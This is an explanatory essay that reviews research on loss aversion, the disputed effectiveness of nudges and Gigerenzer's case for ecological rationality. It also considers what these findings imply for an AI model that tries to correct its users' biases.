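The average matters less if people differ widely, and they seem to. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured λ in three representative surveys of American adults, with 3,000 participants in total and real payments. Colin Camerer worked on both this study and the meta-analysis that found a mean of 1.955. Each question was based on the person's earlier answers, so 10 or 20 simple choices were enough to estimate an individual's λ. The procedure initially assumed that people were loss averse, with an average λ of 2.3, so any bias from that assumption would have hidden loss tolerance.

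About half of the general population was loss tolerant. The three main estimates were 57%, 47% and 55%, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% in matching studies of students at the University of Pittsburgh. One question offered an even chance to win $10 or lose $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, and with ρ = 1 it appeals only to someone with a λ below 0.83. In the general population 60% took it, compared with 28% of students. Before seeing the results, 87 economists predicted 31% for students, which was nearly right, and 30% for the general population, which was half the true figure. Only 10% of the economists said they would take the bet themselves.

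Chapman and colleagues give good evidence that participants were not just careless or happy to gamble with money the survey had given them. Random answers would have produced 50% acceptance, not 60%, and 53% of participants were still loss tolerant after the researchers excluded everyone who had failed an attention check. Participants also turned down some gambles. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. A model in which people treated every outcome as a gain, because they had started with free money, predicted their choices much less accurately than one in which they treated losses as losses.

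The surveys may have exaggerated how loss tolerant some people were, because they offered worse and worse bets to people who kept accepting them. According to the work on ranges, seeing large losses can lower λ. But this can't easily explain the gap between the general population and students, because the students' questions were chosen in the same way. The gap also appeared with more traditional lists of bets, where 54% or 42% of the population was loss tolerant, depending on the format, compared with 35% or 23% of students.

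Earlier researchers could have missed loss-tolerant people for two reasons. Most studied students, and even then about a third of participants in eleven previous studies were loss tolerant. Others used bets that could not reveal loss tolerance. One large survey of the general population, which reported a median λ of 2.38, offered 56 bets, none of which lost money on average.

Loss aversion was more common among people of high cognitive ability, though one would expect the opposite if it were simply a failure to think. The top third of participants in cognitive ability accepted 35% of the bets that lost money on average, while the bottom third accepted 60%. But the top third also accepted fewer of the bets that made money on average (65% versus 74%). The correlation between ability and λ was only 0.20, and the few other studies of the question have had mixed results.

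Loss-tolerant people also gambled more, held a larger share of their assets in stocks, had fewer assets in total and had recently suffered more financial shocks. Chapman and colleagues suggest that loss tolerance may be more harmful than loss aversion, but they can't tell whether it leads to losses or whether people who suffer many losses get used to them.

### Correcting one user

Suppose an assistant assumes that every user has a λ of 2 and corrects for this by halving the weight the user gives to losses. For someone with a λ of 2, a $100 loss weighs as much as a $200 gain, and the correction reduces this to $100. This user would refuse a coin flip that wins $120 or loses $100, but the assistant would take it, for an average profit of $10. For someone with a λ of 0.8, a $100 loss weighs as much as an $80 gain, and the correction reduces this to $40. This user would rightly refuse a flip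 that wins $60 or loses $100, but the assistant would take it, for an average loss of $20. The correction pushes the second user further toward risks that loss-tolerant people already take too readily by the standard of expected value, which may or may not be the right standard for a person's feelings about losses.

If about half of users are loss tolerant, a designer cannot ignore them as rare exceptions. The assistant could not identify these users from their demographic profiles, since more than 40% of every group that Chapman and colleagues examined took the $10 or $12 bet. It could not use the endowment effect either, because most participants showed that effect and it did not correlate with their λ. A language model may also introduce an error of its own, since Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models given a paper reporting strong loss aversion became more loss averse in their own choices.

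The assistant could measure each user's λ instead, but the result would be approximate and might not last. When Chapman and colleagues retested people about six months later, 71% of those who had been loss tolerant and 67% of those who had been loss averse were still in the same category. With two categories of roughly equal size, guessing would be right about half the time. The correlation between the two measurements of λ was 0.38. Risk aversion and patience, measured with the same adaptive method, were about as stable (0.41 and 0.45), and more traditional measures of risk aversion were less stable (0.26 to 0.33).

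## Whether nudges work: meta-analyses and field trials

Governments began using nudges to steer people past their supposed biases without measuring anyone's loss aversion (λ). A nudge usually gives everyone the same reminder or preselected option, whether or not they have the bias. Nudges are the largest existing test of correcting biases at scale, because hundreds of experiments have measured their effects. Most researchers now accept that the published studies exaggerate the average effect, but they disagree about by how much.

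### The dispute over 0.43

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. Some nudges changed the information people saw, for example through a letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbors'. Others changed the structure of the choice, for example by setting a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The rest used reminders or commitments to help people do what they already intended. In the corrected version of the paper, the average effect was d = 0.43.

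Mertens and colleagues also found that small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. They calculated that the true average could be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case, and they kept 0.43 as their main estimate.

The same journal published three critical letters in July 2022. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated the average effect at 0.04 after that adjustment. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, added that an average may not represent effects this varied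 and skewed, regardless of publication bias.

### How a selection model corrects an average

Suppose researchers run 100 studies of a nudge whose true effect is d = 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.20. About 17 studies will find a significant effect, with an average of 0.50, and the other 83 will average 0.14. If journals publish all 17 significant results but only one in five of the others, readers will see about 17 of each, with an average effect of 0.32. Someone who knew the one-in-five rate could recover the true effect of 0.20 by counting each published nonsignificant result five times.

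A selection model works in much the same way, but the publication rate has to be estimated from the published results. Analysts typically assume that true effects follow a bell curve, then find the combination of curve and publication rates that best explains those results. A pattern of many results just past the significance threshold and few just short of it suggests that journals or researchers held back some nonsignificant results.

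Maier and colleagues combined selection models with a second type of correction, which measures how much reported effects grow as studies become less precise and uses that trend to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. They gave more weight to models that predicted the data better.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d (95% interval) | Corrected, using only each study's most precise result |
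|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance, including reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

For information nudges, the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it wasn't. For structure nudges, and for all nudges together, the data barely favored either possibility. "No evidence" in the letter's title therefore meant the question was open, but many people read it as proof that nudges fail. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they would have titled the letter "No Overall Evidence".

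### Pasta, menus and bedtimes

The *Rejoinder* was a response to *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a Data Colada post in which Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn argued that both the 0.43 average and its corrected versions were meaningless. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. The largest food effect (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when they were served 50% more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told them it hadn't involved a nudge. The smallest food effect (−0.24) came from an online survey in which one menu listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two is 1.42, which wouldn't help someone planning a third food nudge.

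The largest reminder effect (1.18) came from a study of texts sent to teenagers about their bedtimes. The texts had no significant effect across all 46 participants, but they had a significant effect among the 20 who were white, and the meta-analysis included only the result for those 20.

Maier and colleagues agreed that such different interventions shouldn't be pooled, and said they had done so only because Mertens and colleagues had. But they defended using averages as a check on small studies. Few people would trust a restaurant with two five-star ratings over one with 200 ratings averaging 4.7. For the same reason, Maier and colleagues would pull the estimate for the bedtime texts toward the average for similar nudges, which reduces it from 1.18 to 0.07. A result from 20 people clearly needs some adjustment, but how much depends on which other nudges count as similar, which was the point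 in dispute.

In September 2026 Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* questioned the assumption that the effects of nudges follow a bell curve. A bell curve centered near zero implies nearly as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, but about 91% of the published estimates are positive. Models that assume this curve therefore imply that researchers obtained many negative results and didn't publish them. The published record would look the same if most nudges did little, some did a lot and hardly any backfired, so the models can't distinguish the two cases.

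This is a serious objection to the near-zero average, but the estimate Replication Index offers instead is less useful, because someone planning a nudge doesn't know whether its effect will be positive. Replication Index estimates that nudges with positive results have an average effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. But an average over positive effects is always positive. If true effects were spread evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, about what Maier and colleagues estimated, half of all nudges would backfire and the other half would still average 0.26.

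### The records of two nudge units

With a complete set of trials, researchers don't have to guess what is missing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained one from two large American nudge units, teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. Most tested a reworded letter, postcard or email, such as one encouraging service members to re-enroll in a retirement savings plan. According to Conversable Economist's *Second thoughts about nudge based behavioral policies* (2023), nudges in academic journals raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those in the complete records raised it by 1.4 points. These are increases of about 33% and 8% relative to the comparison groups.

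DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between the effects reported in academic journals and those in nudge units' trials. Without it, the journal average would be roughly 3.6 percentage points. They also asked people to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials, and people who ran nudges professionally came much closer than academics did.

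Data Colada found that leaving out one paper lowers the 8.7-point average to 6.4. In that paper, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same supposedly tripled the organic share, from 25% to 76%, but the researchers had not randomly assigned shoppers to the comparison group. Mertens and colleagues object that only 7% of the studies DellaVigna and Linos analyzed would have qualified for their own meta-analysis, partly because many combined several techniques. The two averages therefore describe different kinds of nudges. The 1.4-point average is the better forecast for an ordinary message sent to many people, because it does not depend on a model of unpublished studies.

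### Newer meta-analyses

A 2025 meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues, summarized in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was d = 0.27, but it fell to 0.004 after a correction for the larger effects in small studies. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far. Small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, since a researcher can explain something in person to 50 people but not to 50,000. Most of the 14 meta-analyses were of low quality, and only three were preregistered.

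*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of behavior such as saving energy and recycling. The average benefit was 0.09 before correction and zero after it, and the data were 63.5 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. But almost all of the evidence for no effect came from the correction for small studies. With selection models alone, the estimate was 0.06 and the data favored neither possibility. Most of the interventions were information, social comparisons or attempts to engage people. The category labeled "nudges" had only 11 estimates, with a corrected average of 0.17 and an interval from zero to 0.45.

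Both of these results depend heavily on the assumption that bias explains why small studies find larger effects, which weakens them as independent confirmation of the near-zero average from 2022. František Bartoš also worked on both the 2022 letter and the climate analysis, which used a newer version of the letter's method.

### Defaults and reminders

Defaults had the largest average effect of the nine techniques that Mertens and colleagues compared (d = 0.62 in the first version of their paper), while reminders averaged 0.29. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, looked only at field experiments and found that changing how much effort an option took worked better than targeting people's intrinsic motivation. Szaszi and colleagues saw no reason to expect large effects from nudges in general, but named defaults as an exception. Hu and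 colleagues found a smaller gap between structure nudges (0.40) and information nudges (0.23), and that gap could have been due to chance.

The nudge units' trials can't settle this because they hardly ever tested defaults. DellaVigna and Linos found only one trial that did, and they left it out of their main analysis. Their 1.4-point estimate therefore applies to reminders, simplified letters and reworded appeals. The weak results for reworded appeals fit the evidence on goal framing, where stressing losses instead of gains changed little.

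Even a large default effect may not change the outcome that matters. A well-known comparison of European countries found that the share of people registered as organ donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where registration was automatic. But according to a summary quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Default Nudges*, after countries adopted presumed consent, donations rose impressively in Belgium but did not change or even fell in Singapore, Brazil, Chile, Sweden and Wales.

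A default also works on people who didn't notice it or didn't care, so its effect doesn't show that anyone had been making a mistake. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that nudges work about equally well whether people decide automatically or deliberate, and whether or not they know about the nudge. The effect did depend on whether people already wanted the option. An AI assistant that fills in a form and asks for approval is setting a default, and many of its users will accept it for reasons unrelated to any bias.

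Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude in a 2025 review that researchers still can't reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

### Signing at the top

Government agencies adopted one nudge that was later found to be based partly on fabricated data. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. Their idea was that signing reminds people of their moral standards, and that a reminder at the end comes too late. In a laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed first exaggerated their score on a set of puzzles, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed last, even though reporting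 more miles could raise their premiums.

The same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported in 2020 that they could not replicate the effect. Five looser tests with 4,559 people in total found no effect, and neither did a preregistered repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants. They also published the insurance data, in which the two groups' earlier odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles. Random assignment should have made a difference that large almost impossible.

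In August 2021 Data Colada published an analysis of the file by anonymous researchers. The numbers of miles driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, with none above that, whereas real drivers' mileage would cluster around typical distances. About half of the earlier readings also seemed to be copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 added. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating anything. The journal retracted the paper. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the laboratory experiment, which Gino had run. Gino denied wrongdoing, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

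The corrections used in the nudge dispute would not have caught the fabricated insurance data, because they give the most weight to large, precise studies and the data covered more than 13,000 policies. The researchers called the effect into question by repeating the experiment, and their release of the original file exposed the fabrication.

### Whether small effects are useless

Jason Hreha's *The Death Of Behavioral Economics*, published in The Behavioral Scientist, spread at the same time as the news about the insurance data. It argues that the field's core findings are failing to replicate and that its interventions barely work. Hreha, who has run behavioral experiments outside the laboratory since 2011, cites the nudge-unit result. He argues that a gain of about 1% is probably not worth having because every intervention takes staff time to set up and track, and that a creative solution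 designed for the situation should produce at least 3% or 4%. In *Beware of Behavioral Economics*, also in The Behavioral Scientist, he compares the field to a financial adviser caught overstating returns sixfold.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *On Hreha On Behavioral Economics* that the value of a small effect depends on how many people it reaches. If Uber takes in $10 billion a year, nudging customers to spend 1% more adds $100 million, far more than a team of behavioral economists costs. If a campaign persuaded 1.5% of the 90 million eligible Americans who were then unvaccinated against COVID-19, about 1.4 million more people would get the vaccine. Alexander added that small effects are easy to find by mistake, and that people who promised enormous ones deserve to lose credibility.

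Alexander is more convincing about usefulness. The 1.4-point effect comes from complete records of very large trials, so it is unlikely to be an artifact, and it is an 8% relative increase, which is larger than Hreha's "1%" suggests. Mertens and colleagues describe a similar case. In a trial with 600,000 households, letters comparing neighbors' energy use cut consumption by only 2%, but a short-term price increase of 11% to 20% would have about the same effect. The vaccine figure is more doubtful, because people who had already turned down a free vaccine may be harder to persuade than the average recipient of a government letter. Hreha is right that anyone who planned around the published figure of 8.7 points would have been badly misled.

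The argument that small effects add up at scale works for an agency that counts results across a population. A message with a 1.4-percentage-point effect changes the behavior of about one recipient in 70. An assistant whose reminders worked equally well would have to interrupt a single user about 70 times to change one decision. Its developer could still report a gain across millions of users, as Uber could in Alexander's example, where the extra $100 million comes from the customers.

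## When simple rules beat calculation: the evidence for ecological rationality

Researchers running nudge trials judge a nudge successful when more people do what it encourages, which assumes that those people were choosing badly before. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has argued since the early 1990s that many of them weren't. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he accuses researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors where people made only random errors or none at all.

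Gigerenzer accepts that people make mistakes, but he thinks a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. He calls this view ecological rationality. He thinks heuristics are most useful under uncertainty, when nobody can list all the possible outcomes and their consequences in advance, as in buying a house but not in roulette. If he is right, an assistant that replaces a user's rule of thumb with a calculation could make the user's decisions worse.

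### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, base this claim on a standard result from statistics. Suppose a method learns from a sample of past cases and then predicts new ones. Averaged over all the samples it might have learned from,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth, not a cognitive bias. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

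Suppose a heuristic has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a more flexible model has no bias but a variance of 9. Noise adds the same amount of error to both, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

| | Heuristic | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the original data | 2² + 1 = 5 | 0² + 9 = 9 |
| Error with ten times the data | 2² + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0² + 0.9 = 0.9 |

With the original amount of data, the heuristic is wrong on average but usually closer to the truth than the calculation. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, then with m times as much data the heuristic's error is 4 + 1/m and the calculation's is 9/m. These are equal when m is 2, so the heuristic loses its advantage once the data doubles.

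Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000, then used the curves to predict temperatures outside the sample. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) gave the best predictions. The more complex curves fitted chance variation in the sample as well as the underlying pattern, a problem called overfitting. In an invented climate where the true pattern was a cubic curve, a quadratic curve predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 polynomial could match the true pattern exactly.

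### Take-the-best against regression

Take-the-best is the heuristic that Gigerenzer's group has studied most. It uses yes-or-no clues to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people.

1. Go through the clues in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers a clue gives in the cases where it distinguishes between the two.
2. Stop at the first clue that is true of one city and not of the other.
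3. Choose the city for which it is true, and ignore all the remaining clues.

Suppose a team in the top soccer league has a validity of 87%, an airport 80% and a university 70%. If only city A has a team, and only city B has an airport and a university, the rule picks A. A simple tally of the clues favoring each city would pick B.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared these rules with multiple regression, which gives each clue the weight that best fits the known data. They used 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half the data and predicted the other half. Regression best fit the half it learned from, but on average it was the least accurate on new cases. Take-the-best was the most accurate, although it looked up only 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other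 two methods. Gigerenzer's team had asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result. The theorists typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none expected it to win.

Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) ran a harder test, comparing take-the-best with methods that included a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. On the city problem, take-the-best won or tied when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities and lost when they learned from more. Brighton then noticed that the final test had included the cities used for learning, which favored methods that overfit. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. But even the largest sample was only part of a list of cities, so we can't infer from this result how the rule would do against a model trained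 on millions of examples.

Take-the-best seems to win because it ignores how the clues relate to one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a more careful version that ranks each clue by how well it works on the pairs that earlier clues left undecided. This version fits known data better, but on new cities it did no better than the complex rivals. In one artificial environment, though, the original rule did worse than the careful version: it had no bias there, but its variance was higher.

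Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove that take-the-best and tallying are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions, which no amount of data can change. Gradually weakening those assumptions turns each heuristic into ordinary regression, and the models between these two extremes predicted best. They therefore reject the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself.

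In the earlier example, averaging the heuristic and the flexible model can do better than using either alone. If their errors are random and independent, an average that gives the heuristic 64% of the weight has an expected squared error of about 3.2, compared with 5 for the heuristic and 9 for the flexible model. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a practical version, a regression that penalizes departures from the heuristic's answer. An assistant could likewise treat a user's rule of thumb as a starting point and depart from it only when there is enough data.

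### Dividing money equally

Many people spread their savings evenly over the funds they are offered. This approach, called the 1/N rule, requires no estimates, though it can look lazy next to mean-variance optimization, the textbook method for finding the mix of assets with the best balance of return and risk. The textbook method requires an estimate of every asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with every other asset's return. For 50 assets, that comes to 1,325 estimates.

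DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimizing models, including several designed to reduce estimation errors, on seven sets of financial data. They judged each model on returns they had not used to fit it. None of the 14 was consistently better than dividing money equally among the assets, whether judged by return relative to risk, by the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead, or by the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimizing models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

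Gigerenzer uses the second figure to tell a story in which investors can switch to the complicated mathematics in the year 2500. Jason Collins checked the research behind it and calls the full picture "messier" in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. The 500 years come from simulations based on one country's market, and "none was consistently better" doesn't mean that equal division always won. Changing the length of the data window or the holding period has not reliably helped optimization beat it. In the Chinese stock market, however, optimization had a clear advantage with many assets. Trading costs removed nearly all of that advantage, except in versions that barred investors from betting on falling prices.

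The share that equal division puts into stocks also depends on which funds are available. An employee who divides contributions equally will put 80% into stocks if the pension plan offers four stock funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it offers one stock fund and four bond funds. An assistant has good reason to ask whether this level of risk suits the user, but much weaker reason to replace the equal split with an optimized one.

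### Three coin flips and the hot hand

In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that basketball players do not have hot streaks. Nearly all players, coaches and fans believed that someone who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. The researchers found no sign of this and called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion." The belief became a standard example of irrationality, partly because professionals refused to give it up.

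More than 30 years later, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that the test contained a mathematical error. The simplest case is three flips of a fair coin. For each sequence, we calculate what share of the flips that come right after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, TTH | None | Undefined |
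| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences with a defined share are equally likely, so the expected share is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6, or 5/12, which is lower than the 1/2 most people expect.

The flips are still independent. *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015) points out that when the flips from all the sequences are pooled, exactly half of those that follow a head are heads (four out of eight in the table). The average falls below half because it gives every sequence equal weight, so the two heads recorded in HHH count no more than the single tail in THT.

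The 1985 study was open to this problem because it calculated each player's percentages and then averaged them across players. In its main experiment, 26 college players each took up to 100 shots from a distance where they were expected to make about half. They made 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that was not significant. The original researchers assumed that a player with no hot hand would show no difference. But Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a steady 50% shooter taking 100 shots should appear to do 8 points worse after hits than after misses.

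Correcting for each player's own record raised the average difference from 3 percentage points to 13, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 22. For comparison, Miller and Sanjurjo cite a gap of 12 percentage points between the middle-ranked and the best three-point shooter in the NBA. Nineteen of the 25 players for whom they could calculate the difference shot better after hits. A different method, which compared each player's record with random reorderings of the same hits and misses, gave similar results.

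The correction matters even more when players take fewer shots. In a repeat of the experiment, Olympic-level players took 40 shots each, and the raw difference was −2 percentage points while the corrected one was about 18. Corrected estimates were 8 points in a three-point contest and 7 and 4 in two other shooting experiments. So the hot hand is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Miller and Sanjurjo note that players and coaches may still see it where it doesn't exist or react to it too strongly. An assistant that told coaches the hot hand doesn't exist would have spread the researchers' error.

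Gigerenzer uses similar mathematics to defend another intuition, that HHT is more common than HHH. In four flips, 4 of the 16 possible sequences contain HHT and only 3 contain HHH. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, compared with about 50% for HHHH. People who have watched many short runs of flips may have noticed this.

But the defense doesn't cover every case. Gigerenzer agrees that a gambler who expects tails after three heads is wrong. A well-known question from Kahneman and Tversky's early work asked about the exact order of boys and girls in families with six children. The sequence is as long as the whole record, so all orders are about equally likely. By Gigerenzer's own rule, people who thought irregular orders were more common were mistaken.

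### Trick questions and random errors

Overconfidence is another bias that Gigerenzer blames largely on researchers. In a typical study, people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are, and their average confidence is about 10 percentage points higher than the share they get right. One question asks whether New York or Rome is farther south. People reason that the warmer city is probably farther south and choose Rome, but the answer is New York. This reasoning works for most pairs of cities, so a quiz full of exceptions makes people look overconfident. Peter Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 studies and found that this kind of overconfidence practically disappeared in those that used representative sets of questions, which is good evidence that the selection of questions caused much of the effect.

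Gigerenzer's argument about causes of death is less convincing. In one study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones. He attributes this pattern to random error, because it seems to reverse when researchers start from the estimates and look up the true numbers. But purely random errors would mostly cancel out when the group's estimates are averaged, and the average estimates were still too high for rare causes.

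A better defense uses the bias–variance formula. If people know little about a cause of death, they will usually come closer by moving their guess toward a typical number. This biases their estimates for unusual causes but reduces their total error. An assistant could still help by supplying the real figures.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

Gigerenzer also argues that people who respond to framing are often using information conveyed by the wording. "Half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but speakers don't choose between them at random. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) put a full glass and an empty one on a table, then asked people to pour half the water into the empty glass and move the "half empty" glass to the edge. Most people moved the glass that had been full. A listener can therefore infer from "half empty" that the glass was probably fuller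 before.

The same may be true when a doctor says that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation, rather than that 10% are dead. To decide, a patient needs to know how many would survive without the operation, and neither statement includes that. But in experiments by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003), 80% to 94% of speakers chose to talk about survival when the comparison group did worse. A patient who finds the operation more attractive after hearing "90% alive" may have correctly guessed that the doctor recommends it. This defense works only if the speaker is knowledgeable and honest, whereas a food company prints "90% fat-free" because the label sells more food.

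David Mandel suggested that people in the disease problem hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved," and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die." With those readings, the sure program is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so the usual choices are consistent. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* notes that the charge of incoherence assumes the two descriptions are equivalent.

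Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly." With the original wording, 58% chose the sure program when it was described as saving 200 people and 26% when it was described as letting 400 die. With "exactly," the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap shrank by half, but with about 38 people in each group, chance could easily explain the reduction. In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect with the precise wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in an annual classroom demonstration. In two years of data from 250 students, 63% chose the sure program when it was described as saving 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die.

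In a later experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers. Those who took them to mean "at least" showed the framing effect, and those who took them as exact didn't. This fits the theory, but nobody assigned the interpretations at random, and people who read numbers literally may also be more careful in other ways.

DeKay's newer and larger experiment on the disease problem found that a smaller framing effect survived when the options were described completely, so Gigerenzer went too far in 2018 when he wrote that the missing half of the sure program's description "drives the entire effect." DeKay also compared several theories across 18 combinations of wording. The "at least" theory predicted most choices well but left part of the framing effect unexplained. It also fitted the data only if the wording of the risky option mattered nearly twice as much as that of the sure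 one, although Mandel had found that people hear "at least" less often in risky options. The most successful theory assumed that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less extreme than "no people will be saved." Reasonable inference therefore explains part of the framing effect, but the tone of the words seems to contribute too.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

The dispute became personal in the 1990s, and Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* is a guide to it. The exchange began with Gigerenzer's paper *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), which argued, among other things, that many errors arise because experimenters ask about the probability of a single event, and that people do much better with frequencies. For instance, far fewer participants say that feminist bank tellers outnumber bank tellers when they are told that 100 people fit Linda's description.

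Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored important evidence. They had never claimed that heuristics are always bad, and they had themselves reported in 1983 that frequencies reduce the same kind of error in a problem about a health survey. Their main point was that judgments of frequency also show large, systematic biases. In one experiment, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing," and their median answer was 13.4. Others estimated how many would have "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, so the first number can't be larger, but people gave higher estimates for words ending in "ing" because those words are easier to think of.

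Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never simply claimed that frequencies make all the illusions disappear. He objected that Kahneman and Tversky judged people by standards that were too narrow and explained the errors with heuristics so vague that they could account for anything. "Availability," for example, can mean how many examples come to mind or how quickly the first one does. When Gigerenzer's group measured both for letters of the alphabet, neither predicted people's frequency judgments.

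Kahneman and Tversky were right about the word-ending problem, where simple logic determines the correct answer and people still make the error when the question is asked in frequencies. In other experiments, frequencies sometimes improved judgments, sometimes made them worse and often made no difference. They help greatly with one important task, interpreting medical test results. After learning to restate probabilities as counts of patients, 87% of 160 gynecologists could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, compared with 21% before. Gigerenzer has the stronger argument about vagueness, because an assistant can't use a heuristic without a precise definition to predict when a user will go wrong.

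### Who gets the textbook answer

Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed a way to decide whether people's answers or the experimenters' standards are at fault when the two conflict. If the most common answer to a problem is the sensible one, more able people should give it more often. On many reasoning problems, however, they found that students with higher SAT scores were more likely to give the textbook answer. This is evidence against the claim that the textbook standards are generally wrong, although able students may also be better at guessing what an experimenter wants.

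The test is less helpful for choices about money and risk. Stanovich and West later found that many biases, including framing and sunk cost effects, had little or no relation to cognitive ability when each person saw only one version of the problem. Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion more often among people of high cognitive ability, so by this test the supposed bias would even look like the better response.

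Gigerenzer instead asks whether a bias harms people. He cites a 2016 review he wrote with Ralph Hertwig and Hal Arkes, one of the researchers behind the theater-ticket study. They found over 100 studies of people with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could repeatedly take money from such people by offering a series of swaps, but none of the studies showed this happening. They also found little evidence that framing effects harm people's health, wealth or happiness. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove there is none. Some biases do have a measurable cost. Odean's investors, for example, paid extra tax because they sold their winning shares and kept the losing ones.

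### When the environment changes

*Cognitive success* explains that no method of prediction is reliable in every environment. This supports Gigerenzer's case for having many specialized rules, but it also means people must pick the right rule for the situation. The contests between take-the-best and regression ran on computers, so they show that the rule can predict well, but they don't show that people use it or that they stop using it where it fails.

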